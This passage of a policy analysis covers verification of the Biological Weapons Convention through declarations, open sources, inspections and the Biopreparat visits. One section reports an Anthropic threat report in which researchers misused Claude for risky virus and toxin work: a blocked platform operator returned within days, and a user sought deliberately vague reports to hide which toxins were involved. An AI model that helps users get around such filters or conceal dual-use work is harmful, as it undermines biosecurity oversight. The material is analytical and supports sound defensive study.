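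Some Soviet institutes made medical products, so part of what Moscow declared was true. Until members added Form F in 1991, no declaration form directly covered offensive programmes. The Soviet Union could mislead other governments for years mostly by describing its laboratories selectively. Other members had no procedure for challenging a declaration, and they learned most about the Soviet weapons programme from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

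In 1992 the new Russian government filled in Form F. It admitted that an offensive research programme had existed from 1946 until March 1992, about seventeen years after the BWC came into force. But it gave little detail about Biopreparat's part in the programme and denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons. Former Soviet scientists described large-scale production. Britain and the United States thought the return incomplete and pressed Russia for more, which led to an agreement on visits to its sites. For years afterwards, the US State Department complained in its compliance reports that Russia's returns did not show whether it had destroyed the programme's weapons or converted them to peaceful use.

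A partial admission deserves some credit, because a government that meant only to deceive could have left the form blank and kept Biopreparat hidden. But a government gives up little by admitting what defectors have already exposed, and doing so may persuade other governments to stop asking. The admission is best judged by whether it goes beyond what outsiders already knew. By that test, the Russian return did fairly well on dates, because it officially ended decades of denial, but badly on institutes and quantities.

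If offensive work continued until March 1992, as Russia declared in its 1992 return, then the Soviet returns for the late 1980s falsely presented the work as peaceful. An analyst can reach that conclusion by comparing the returns, without a defector or satellite imagery. But the comparison became possible only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

### The American projects that no return mentioned

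On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, the New York Times described three secret American biodefence projects that had not appeared in the country's annual returns. In one, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it would behave. In another, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The agency made only a harmless microbe there. The third was a plan to recreate a modified bacterium that Russian scientists had described and test whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

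The Bush administration said that all three were defensive and lawful. The purpose test permits protective work, which clearly includes testing a vaccine. The bomblet falls under a separate paragraph of Article I, which bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems if their design is meant for using germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Defenders of the project argued that a model without a working fuse, tested with harmless material to measure a threat, was not designed for either use. They added that a country can't prepare for an attack if it isn't allowed to find out what one would be like.

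Critics, including some former American officials, replied that the paragraph on weapons contains no exception for protective work, unlike the one on agents, and they took the omission to be deliberate. They also worried that if a good motive makes a copied bomb lawful, any state can build one and call it threat assessment, and outsiders will have no way to tell whether that is true.

The Nevada plant is the easiest to defend in law because it made nothing harmful, and the vaccine test is defensible so long as the quantity stayed small. The bomblet is the hardest to judge because the legal wording supports arguments on both sides. It seems clear that secrecy made all three projects look worse. If American analysts had found an undeclared germ plant in an Iraqi desert, their first assumption would probably not have been that it was built to study terrorism.

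The omission proves much less than critics sometimes implied. The returns are a political commitment, so leaving out a project does not in itself breach the treaty. Form A concentrates on facilities that devote a substantial part of their resources to biodefence, so a government can argue that it need not declare a small or temporary project. The United States also had a plausible reason for silence, because a report on how easily someone could build a germ plant would interest people who wanted to build one. Both the Soviet Union and the United States left things out, but only the Soviet omissions concealed a weapons programme that was later acknowledged. An analyst who finds an undeclared project has good reason to ask about its purpose, but needs other evidence to determine it.

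### What American laboratories have to report

A state can declare only what it knows about, so its returns depend partly on what laboratories must tell their own government. In the United States, this is largely determined by who funds the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. Outside that programme, federal rules generally don't apply to privately funded research.

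The rules on funded research have been unsettled since 2025. A policy on risky pathogen work, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

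The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and three older ones. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in one of several defined ways and could seriously harm society. Before an agency can fund work that might meet that definition, an independent body must review it. The policy relies on judgements of risk rather than the old lists of agents, so it has some of the breadth and vagueness of the BWC's purpose test.

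The system relies mainly on declarations. A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls under the definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the denials each year, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25 per cent, a false denial would have a 75 per cent chance of escaping the sample. A laboratory that filed one a year for five years would have about a 24 per cent chance of escaping every time. Those odds would deter some people, but the body is free to audit far fewer denials, and an auditor who draws a false one still has to recognise it.

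Private money gets different treatment depending on where a researcher spends it:

- An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must look for risky research paid for by others, and report it every year. The agency treats the report as proprietary, so the public may never see it.
- A company or institute with no federal funding has no duty to report. The government "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failure may affect its chances of federal money later, which is no threat to a firm that doesn't want any.

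Officials know about this gap. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order that began the process, set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that reaching all American organisations will take legislation, and it assigns an interagency group to explore the options. The ban also excludes most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. If a funded laboratory then proposes to make the designed agent, the policy applies.

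Much of the new system doesn't exist yet. One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, is working to the shorter deadline, which falls in mid-November 2026. The projects it paused in 2025 as potentially dangerous will stay paused until its requirements are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

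NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules. At present, institutions that fall under the rules send NIH yearly updates on the committee that reviews their experiments. Under the draft that NIH (2026) put out for comment until 19 October, they would instead sign an assurance every four years and post the committee's current membership on their own websites. Outsiders could then compare current members with past ones only if someone had saved the old lists. The draft would also cover more research, including work with unmodified human pathogens. These rules too would apply as a condition of NIH funding.

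### What a declaration is good for

Declarations from secretive organisations are poor evidence that the statements in them are true, but they are useful because they commit the organisation to a version of events before it knows what else an inspector will find. Suppose an institute's director signs a list of four pathogens and a sample later reveals a fifth. The director must then say that the list was wrong, that the sample is wrong or that the fifth pathogen arrived later, and the inspector can check each explanation. Without the list, the director could say that the pathogen had always been there and nobody had asked.

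An inspector can check a declaration for omissions only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "On 1 March the institute held these four agents, in this building, and no others" meets that standard, while "We work on vaccines" is too vague to commit the director to anything. An inspector who can influence the form should therefore ask for dates, places, quantities and a named signatory who must explain any discrepancy, and should keep every superseded version.

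Under the American policy, false statements of this kind can have legal consequences. Funding agreements are to treat compliance as material to the government's decision to pay, using the language of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Under that law, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who knows that a denial was false might therefore have both the evidence and a reason to come forward, whereas readers of a confidence-building return cannot count on such an informant.

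## Gathering evidence without the organisation's help

Besides informants, an inspector can use other sources that the organisation does not control, such as the journals that print its scientists' papers, the firms that sell it equipment and the public offices that advertise its contracts. The inspector can consult many of these before asking to enter a site, and without telling the organisation. The inspector can seldom establish from them what a laboratory's work is for, but can find evidence that contradicts a declaration and learn which building or purchase to ask about.

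### What each outside source can show

Publications show who works on what, with whom and with whose money, and a gap in them can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Biology groups usually stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as a grant running out, a professor moving or a pending patent. An analyst can check by following the individual authors. If they now publish elsewhere on other subjects, that explains the gap. If six of them have kept their posts at the institute but published nothing for four years, that is a reason to ask the director for an explanation.

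Published work can also raise a false alarm. The Washington Times (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies suspect Chinese research on marine toxins, officially meant to prevent seafood poisoning, is a cover for weapons development. The agencies may have secret evidence for this, but the research alone is weak evidence, because a country that eats a lot of shellfish would have good reason to do it anyway.

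Patents reveal methods that an organisation thought worth protecting, and they name inventors whom its declaration may not mention. But they tend to describe more work than the organisation has done. American law lets applicants describe experiments they have not performed, provided they don't claim to have performed them, and lawyers often list every organism on which a method might work. A patent may therefore name many pathogens that the laboratory has never handled.

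A tender, which is a public invitation to bid for a contract, can show when an expansion took place and in which building. If an institute declares that a building is a warehouse, a tender for specialised air filters there contradicts that declaration. But the purchasing office may have copied the specification from an older contract, or may be buying for several institutes at once.

Trade records show what crossed a border, but the buyer they name may be a distributor. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a user of the company's Claude AI models who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user was seeking European goods through Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries, and told suppliers only that the buyer was a research organisation. The goods included magnetometers and oxygen systems for aircrew, not biological equipment, but a customs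 analyst would have the same trouble identifying the real buyer of a centrifuge. It is also common to mistake a distributor's bulk order for one laboratory's stockpile.

The VEREX experts saw little value in satellite images in 1993. Commercial images are much sharper now, and can show a new wing, a new fence or a full car park outside a building that is said to have closed. They still can't show what the tanks inside contain, and legitimate animal-disease laboratories also have fences and large ventilation units.

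Public health data can reveal an outbreak near a laboratory that holds the same pathogen. The outbreak may still be natural, because governments often put disease institutes where the disease already occurs. A possible plague death in Russia has revived fears of laboratory leaks, according to a BMJ article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Leaks do happen, but plague also occurs naturally in Russia. The data also tend to arrive late because, as the Belfer Center notes, health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. They will not reveal a secret project that infects nobody.

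Former staff are the only people on this list who may know the purpose of the work first-hand, and defectors did more than anyone to expose the Soviet programme. But they can also lie, as did an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who invented mobile germ laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for war in 2003. Truthful witnesses may also mislead an inspector if they never learned what their work was for. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, described scientists who found this out only after promotion into an inner circle. Their junior colleagues might have sincerely told an inspector that the research was peaceful.

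Suppliers' records helped to expose false declarations in Iraq. Such records include invoices, delivery notes, repair logs and orders for synthetic DNA. Firms that sell synthetic DNA increasingly check what customers order, and UNIDIR (2026) describes an open-source tool they can use to screen for risky sequences, made by the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. A match may still be innocent, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives and vaccine developers need pieces of the pathogens they target.

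How much of this an outsider may lawfully collect varies by country, but the general position is roughly this:

| Source | Lawful access for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Publications and patents | Open to anyone, sometimes for a fee; patent applications usually appear about 18 months after filing |
| Tenders | Open where the law requires public notices; defence purchases are often exempt |
| Trade records | National totals are public; some countries allow the sale of shipment records, others keep them confidential |
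| Satellite images | On sale commercially, unless a government restricts them |
| Public health data | Totals are often public; patient records are not |
| Former staff | Free to talk in principle, but secrecy laws or contracts may bind them |
| Suppliers' records | Available only with the supplier's consent or under a legal power, such as a court order |

An analyst abroad can usually read a military institute's tender without much risk, but a local researcher who collects the same tender, photographs the gate and asks the neighbours about deliveries might be charged with espionage. Whoever commissions the research should consider this risk before asking for local help.

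### The laboratory in Reedley

Most of these sources work best on organisations that publish, patent and bid for contracts. None of them helped uncover a private laboratory in Reedley, a Californian town of about 25,000 people. Late in 2022 a local code enforcement officer noticed a putrid smell and a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Her inquiries led to the laboratory, which contained vials labelled with the names of diseases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme to sell millions of faulty COVID* (2026).

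The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, ran a company that sold Covid tests. Several authorities might seem to have had a duty to know about his freezers, but the limits of their remits explain why they could miss them:

- The Federal Select Agent Program does not require a laboratory to register if it holds only unlisted pathogens.
- NIH and other research funders oversee work at institutions they pay, and Zhu's business was selling test kits.
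- Clinical-laboratory regulators license laboratories that test patients' samples, which a warehouse with no patients does not do.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates test kits, so it had reason to examine the company's products, but it does not keep a register of pathogen collections.
- The annual BWC return has no form for a private warehouse.

Before any of them discovered the problem, a dissatisfied customer's civil lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection in 2022 of the company's earlier premises in Fresno. Inspectors found an unsanitary warehouse with no ability to manufacture Covid tests. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name, and the move attracted the FDA's attention, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty for operating separate*. When investigators from the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met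 him in May 2023, he gave them a false name.

Former and current staff knew a good deal. Evidence at the trial showed that Zhu and his partner had hired people without relevant experience who "would not ask any questions", some of them through a public body that helps unskilled workers find jobs. Several testified that they knew the business was dishonest but feared Zhu or feared losing their jobs. A confidential telephone line might have reached these staff sooner than any register would have.

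In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud and of making a false statement to the FDA, among other charges, and he faces up to 31 years in prison. His sentencing was delayed in August, which allowed time for a motion for a new trial (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026), and again in October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026). Prosecutors say his partner has fled to China.

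Early in 2026, investigators searched a second suspected laboratory, in a house in Las Vegas, after a tip from someone who had worked there. KTNV traced the house through property records to a company registered under one of Zhu's aliases. The records were public, but a searcher had to know which name to look up.

None of the charges on which the jury convicted Zhu concerned biological weapons, and the case provides little evidence about hostile programmes. It is good evidence that a private laboratory can hold dangerous material without appearing on any relevant register. The case has also prompted a congressional investigation and debate about the lack of laws governing small private laboratories. A legal duty to register would help with honest firms. Telling building inspectors, waste contractors and landlords whom to call if they find labelled vials would probably help more with dishonest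 ones.

### What Anthropic saw its users doing

A laboratory that asks an AI model for help leaves a record with the company that runs the model. Until 2026 outsiders had heard almost nothing about the contents of such records. On 10 September that year Anthropic published a 154-page threat report (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*). Most of it concerns hacking, fraud and propaganda, but five cases involve biology.

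The case with a military connection began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and escape immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of this combination and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions.

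Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. Later material showed Claude helping to edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The write-ups described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, not a gain, which could be camouflage or an accurate description of the results.

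The other four cases are no easier to read:

| Work | What Anthropic saw | What it inferred | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu in mammals | Weeks of planning with older, weaker models, and data files with sample labels | The group probably had the virus, and its plan was at an early stage | Whether the planned experiments took place |
| Poxvirus immune evasion | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | A state-associated laboratory planned to use live virus | Whether anyone would use the results to weaken a virus or to strengthen one |
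| Venom molecules | A database and design software, with painkillers as a stated aim | The same tools could produce paralysing agents | Whether anyone intended that use |
| Redesigned toxins | A request to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | The user was hiding which toxins and proteins were involved | From whom, and why |

Some of the inferences go further than others. Anthropic says all its evidence in the bird flu case points to a plan in its very early phases, but it also cites the case as a sign of active laboratory programmes that develop dangerous materials. Sample labels could support the second claim, but the company has not published them. The vague progress reports look more suspicious, since a researcher normally wants the funder to know what the money bought. But if many officials would read the reports, a researcher with a patent pending might also have asked for vague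 ones.

The affiliation with a military institute is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because armies employ many doctors and pay for many vaccines. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many were worrying, which an analyst would need to know to judge how much an affiliation should count.

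Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of what it knows. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz of the New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The report says that the people involved are working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, was less careful, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. So was the Washington Examiner, which wrote that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons.

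Google made a simpler disclosure in the same week, about a person who had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. The subject of that request is clearer, though the person might have been a terrorist, a fantasist or someone testing the filter. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, in which case the records will be clearest about the people least able to build anything.

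### Checking the company, and hearing the accused

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and readers cannot see the conversations. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication, but Volz does not say that either saw the underlying records. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but cannot tell whether that description is fair. An auditor with access to the records could also check the description against them.

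The company also has an interest in the answer, because it concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users, which it is in a position to run. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and Weber reached a similar one. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and could publish none. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected to the whole arrangement, saying, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," according to Common Dreams.

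Privacy is a harder problem, because scientists put unpublished ideas, patentable designs and colleagues' data into these conversations. Anthropic argues that providers must retain some data to detect misuse, and that seems correct, because nobody can investigate a deleted record. But retention covers every user, and the 30-day search had to cover many innocent projects to find a few doubtful ones. The chikungunya inquiry is easier to defend because it started from a particular request that a filter had blocked, whereas the search started from where people worked. A company could reduce the intrusion by deleting data after a fixed period, recording which employees read it, and requiring a second person to approve any search by affiliation.

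The accused scientists have had no public chance to answer. Anthropic withheld their names for the good reason that identifying them could expose them to harm. But an institute unaware that it is in the report cannot produce the vaccine file that might clear it. Publishing the names before hearing from the institutes would be worse. A government that received the details could instead privately question the institutes' government under Article V of the BWC, which commits members to consult one another about problems. Even a false reply would give an inspector another statement to test.

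### The American proposal for AI-based verification

In September 2025, President Trump promised an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment treated this as a meaningful opportunity, and The Trench explained why. After more than two decades of opposition, Washington seemed ready to consider verification mechanisms for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Trump did not say in the speech what the system would examine.

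The State Department has since described specific applications at meetings in Geneva, according to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay that strongly supports the idea. The essay lists six things to monitor: genetic databases, scientific literature and patents, supply chains, the environment, money flows and the course of epidemics. The list covers only where to look. A specification would also have to cover who runs the software, which data it may use, how often it raises a false alarm and who sees the result.

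One of the essay's central claims is that software can recognise engineered DNA. Even if it could do so perfectly, investigators would learn little about purpose, because vaccine makers, universities and brewers all engineer organisms. A secret programme also has no need to deposit its sequences in a public database. The essay illustrates the method by applying it to the origin of Covid-19, but a case chosen in hindsight cannot show how often investigators using the method would accuse an innocent laboratory.

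There has been practical work, but on other tools. UNIDIR described several after a meeting in Geneva in August 2026:

- VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, and King's College London borrowed a method from nuclear inspection. They mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, listed what an outsider might observe on each, and compared the list with the existing BWC returns. The returns missed some of it.
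- VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg, is training software to notice when the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process differs from what it should be, which could mean that someone has substituted a harmful one. The research is at an early stage, and a plant would have to agree to the monitoring.

Neither is the system that Trump announced. The VERTIC exercise is the more useful model for that system because it starts from what a weapons project would have to do rather than from whatever data are available.

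Even accurate software will also raise mostly false alarms when it scans many laboratories and very few are hiding anything. If ten of the 17,000 institutions that publish in biology hid weapons work, software that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 170 false alarms, so roughly 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. If investigators acted only when two independent signals of that accuracy flagged the same institution, they would catch about eight of the ten and have about two false alarms.

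RAND (2026) recommends combining signals as part of a strategy against AI-assisted biological attacks. It calls for detection systems that can spot patterns in events that look harmless individually, and says that no company, agency or country can build the shared infrastructure alone. But how much this helps depends on how independent the signals are, and they are often related. For example, a large new vaccine grant will increase an institute's purchases, hiring and DNA orders all at once.

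Other governments have had little to respond to. The Kremlin welcomed the announcement within days without committing to anything. Responsible Statecraft warned that progress would require patient, sustained diplomacy. The BWC Working Group has neither adopted nor rejected the idea. At its August 2026 session, the group adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the seventh revision of its main draft went out the following week.

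At the August 2025 talks, a month before Trump's speech, the members had already disagreed about what information such a system could use. Many thought verification should begin with national declarations, which an international body would evaluate. According to CBW Events, some delegations objected to any use of "open sources", and nobody distinguished between kinds of open source. The term could cover a finance ministry's published budget, a satellite photograph and an anonymous post on social media.

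When a government's own budget contradicts its declaration, neither of two objections to open sources justifies ignoring the budget. Objectors reasonably point out that a rival could fabricate an anonymous post. They could also complain that open countries give analysts more to misread, while a closed state looks compliant because it publishes little. The IAEA has used open sources alongside nuclear declarations since the 1990s. BWC members could accept a narrower rule than a general right to use such sources. The international body would have to identify each source, say how it had checked it, and show it to the state concerned before drawing a conclusion. This would exclude tips from people who need to stay anonymous, so members would have to decide separately how to protect informants.

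## Negotiating access to a guarded site

An inspector who has worked through the returns, budgets and tenders should have a short list of rooms to see and people to question. The host controls access to the site, so the two sides have to agree how the visit will run. The terms matter because a host that can choose which rooms the inspector sees can leave out any it wants to hide.

### What to settle before anyone travels

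The most detailed rules in force belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on its territory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure almost hour by hour. The negotiators of the BWC protocol that collapsed in 2001 borrowed much of it. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* shows where their version was softer:

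| | Chemical challenge inspection | Facility investigation in the 2001 BWC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of a council of member states vote against it | Goes ahead only if a majority of the council votes for it |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The same |
| Longest wait for access | 108 hours after the team arrives | 108 hours after the host receives notice |
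| Team | As small as the task allows, with no citizens of the accusing or accused state | Up to 25 people |
| Time limit | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | The same |
| Rooms | Both sides negotiate, but the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" | Both sides negotiate, and the host makes the final decision |
| Samples | The two sides negotiate what to sample | The host may refuse |

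A state hosting a chemical weapons inspection gets twelve hours' notice and can keep inspectors out of its buildings for 108 hours after they land, so five days may pass between the warning and access to the buildings. In the meantime, the inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles as they leave. The drafters designed these checks for chemical weapons, which are bulky, and the same checks would give less assurance outside a microbiology laboratory. Five days is also long enough to clear a bench or rehearse the staff, but not to remove an oversized ventilation system.

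The two sides also need to agree where the site ends. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state draws a line at least ten metres outside the buildings it wants inspected. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the original. If they still disagree after 72 hours, the host's line stands, but the host must still give access to the area inside the original line, so it gains little by arguing.

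Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, a state can reject any proposed inspector when it receives the list of names, but it can't remove anyone from a team once it has been notified of an inspection. A team inspecting a biological site should include someone who has run a production plant, someone who can read financial accounts, and interpreters who know the technical vocabulary.

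Chemical weapons inspectors may interview any member of staff, but only with representatives of the state in the room. The host may object that a question is irrelevant, and if the lead inspector insists that it is relevant, the team must submit it to the host in writing. A technician is unlikely to contradict the director in front of the director's colleagues, so an inspector should ask for private interviews and choose the names from the payroll. Even in private, the technician may not be candid, because they have to keep working there after the inspectors leave. If the host refuses private interviews, the inspector can still put the same questions to several people separately and compare the answers.

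The rules on copying and sampling protect both sides from a later dispute. Inspectors may read any record they consider relevant. The host's staff take the photographs, and normally the samples too, while the inspectors watch. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the host may keep part of every sample. If a sample leaves the site, at least two approved laboratories must test it.

Finally, the parties have to decide who controls the report. After a challenge inspection, the host sees a draft, marks what it considers confidential and proposes changes, but the inspectors' organisation decides which to accept. The report must also assess how much access the host gave. Inspectors should insist on this provision above almost any other, because without it a team that saw half the building may produce a report that reads as if it saw everything. An auditor hired by a drug company or an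 AI developer has to get such terms into the contract.

### How managed access works

Managed access is the set of rules that let a host shield named secrets while still giving inspectors another way to settle their question. Suppose a firm has declared that its largest tank makes an animal vaccine, and a supplier's records suggest that it bought more growth medium than the vaccine needs. The firm doesn't want anyone to see its recipe for the medium or how it controls the tank. Under rules like the chemical ones, the visit might go as follows:

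1. The firm briefs the inspectors on the site and names the two things it wants to protect.
2. The inspectors write a plan built around their question, which is what the tank has made since January and where the medium went.
3. The firm switches off the control screen and blanks out the recipe in its production records. It leaves the dates, batch numbers and quantities visible.
4. To make up for what it has hidden, the firm offers its sales ledger and the regulator's certificate for each batch.
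5. The inspectors match the batch numbers across all three sets of papers and count the unused medium in the storeroom.
6. If the totals agree, the inspectors have their answer and the firm has kept its recipe. If three batches have no certificate and no buyer, the inspectors ask about those three.

The convention also allows a host to cover equipment, remove papers from desks, let inspectors pick a share of the rooms at random, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. The host can also limit a chemical test to whether certain listed substances are present. Mathews (2002), in *The OPCW at five*, describes instruments with "blinded" software that report only a yes or a no. This approach would transfer imperfectly to biology because the BWC has no list of forbidden agents to load into the software.

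Sampling is also more sensitive in biology because a living sample can reproduce, so an inspector who leaves with a little of a firm's production strain may be taking much of what makes the firm valuable. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) brought together members of the Federation of American Scientists and of PhRMA, the drug industry's American lobby. The two groups agreed that managed access should apply to everything inspectors do on site, and that American law should let a private site's manager, not the government, decide what to shield. They disagreed about routine visits, which the scientists thought essential and the industry thought would endanger trade secrets and reputations for too little benefit.

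Letting the site manager decide makes sense at a private firm, because government officials don't know which equipment is secret. It is less helpful at a state weapons laboratory, where the manager and the government have the same interests.

Managed access has mostly worked in routine chemical inspections. Mathews counted eight cases by October 2002 in which inspectors could not settle a question because they lacked access to part of a plant site, and five in which they lacked access to records. The parties later resolved all thirteen. But these were declared industrial sites, and most of their owners presumably had nothing to hide. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first twenty-five years, so the rules had not been tested on a hostile host.

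### When shielding becomes obstruction

The convention forbids a host to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, and a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern in another way. Shielding therefore becomes obstruction when the host withholds one piece of evidence and also blocks the other reasonable ways to get the same answer. For example, a vaccine firm that hides its recipe but opens its ledger is shielding, while one that hides its recipe and makes both the ledger and the storekeeper unavailable is obstructing.

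The inspectors can also look at how the host responds when they try to meet its objection. A host with a real safety concern should welcome visitors who arrive vaccinated and bring their own protective suits. If it then raises a new objection, such as a fire hazard, the original concern was probably a pretext. It is also a bad sign if the host covers much more than it needs to protect its secret, or if it didn't mention the restriction until the team reached the door.

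Managers can obstruct an inspection because they panic or want to conceal an embarrassing accident or a tax problem, so obstruction does not prove a violation. The inspector should therefore record each request, the reason for refusing it, the alternative offered and what that alternative showed. This record would have been especially important under the 2001 BWC draft, because the host had the final decision on access and inspectors would often have left with little else.

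### The visits to Biopreparat

The United States and Britain tried to negotiate this kind of access to the Soviet biological weapons programme, with mixed results. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits on both sides, gives a detailed account in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He advised one of the governments concerned, and the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote, so outsiders could not check his account against them.

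The process began when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat research director, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited their experts to visit. Officials then spent months negotiating the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, recording and vaccinations. The Soviet side used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories for each institute.

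In January 1991 the visitors saw four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and some aerosol test chambers, which are sealed rooms for studying how particles spread through air. The hosts cited quarantine, a reason Kelly considered spurious. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

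The smallpox exchange was probably the most informative moment of the trip. It happened because the visitors could talk to people who had not fully learned the official story, with their superiors close enough to correct them. The salt explanation was weaker evidence. Salt mills exist, and the visitors had neither the time nor the documents to check whether anyone at the institute had ever needed one. They doubted the explanation because a defector had already told them what went on there.

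The Soviet side had begun asking for return visits in late 1990. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive programme that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw derelict filling lines, old bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers, and claimed that the Americans had kept their capability for later use. Kelly thought this claim was an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Ken Alibek, who was on the Soviet team, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the tour convinced him the American programme was over. After defecting, he confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived their visitors.

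### The 1992 statement and its collapse

By September 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had admitted to part of the programme. In Moscow the three governments agreed a joint statement, which the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces. Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines, closed its test site, and cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and their research funding by 30 per cent. It also accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping".

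The same paragraph made the visits subject to "the need to respect proprietary information on the basis of agreed principles", but the three sides did not agree those principles until May 1993, about eight months later. The principles limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access, so the visits were no longer "unrestricted". For military sites, the statement only set up a working group to discuss visits, which would have to be reciprocal. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the difference accurately, but the language about unlimited access made it easy to miss.

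In the first exercise, in November 1992, a Russian commission investigated the institute in St Petersburg where Pasechnik had worked, with American and British observers present. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers went home frustrated.

In late 1993 and January 1994 the visitors went to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. Each visit was supposed to come at 24 hours' notice, though notice on a Friday for a Monday was common. The boundaries of the sites caused more trouble than the notice. Other suspect organisations shared the locations at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and the Russians defined each site by its legal owner. They would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up one of their four sites. A rule that drew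 a line around buildings, like the chemical one, would have prevented this.

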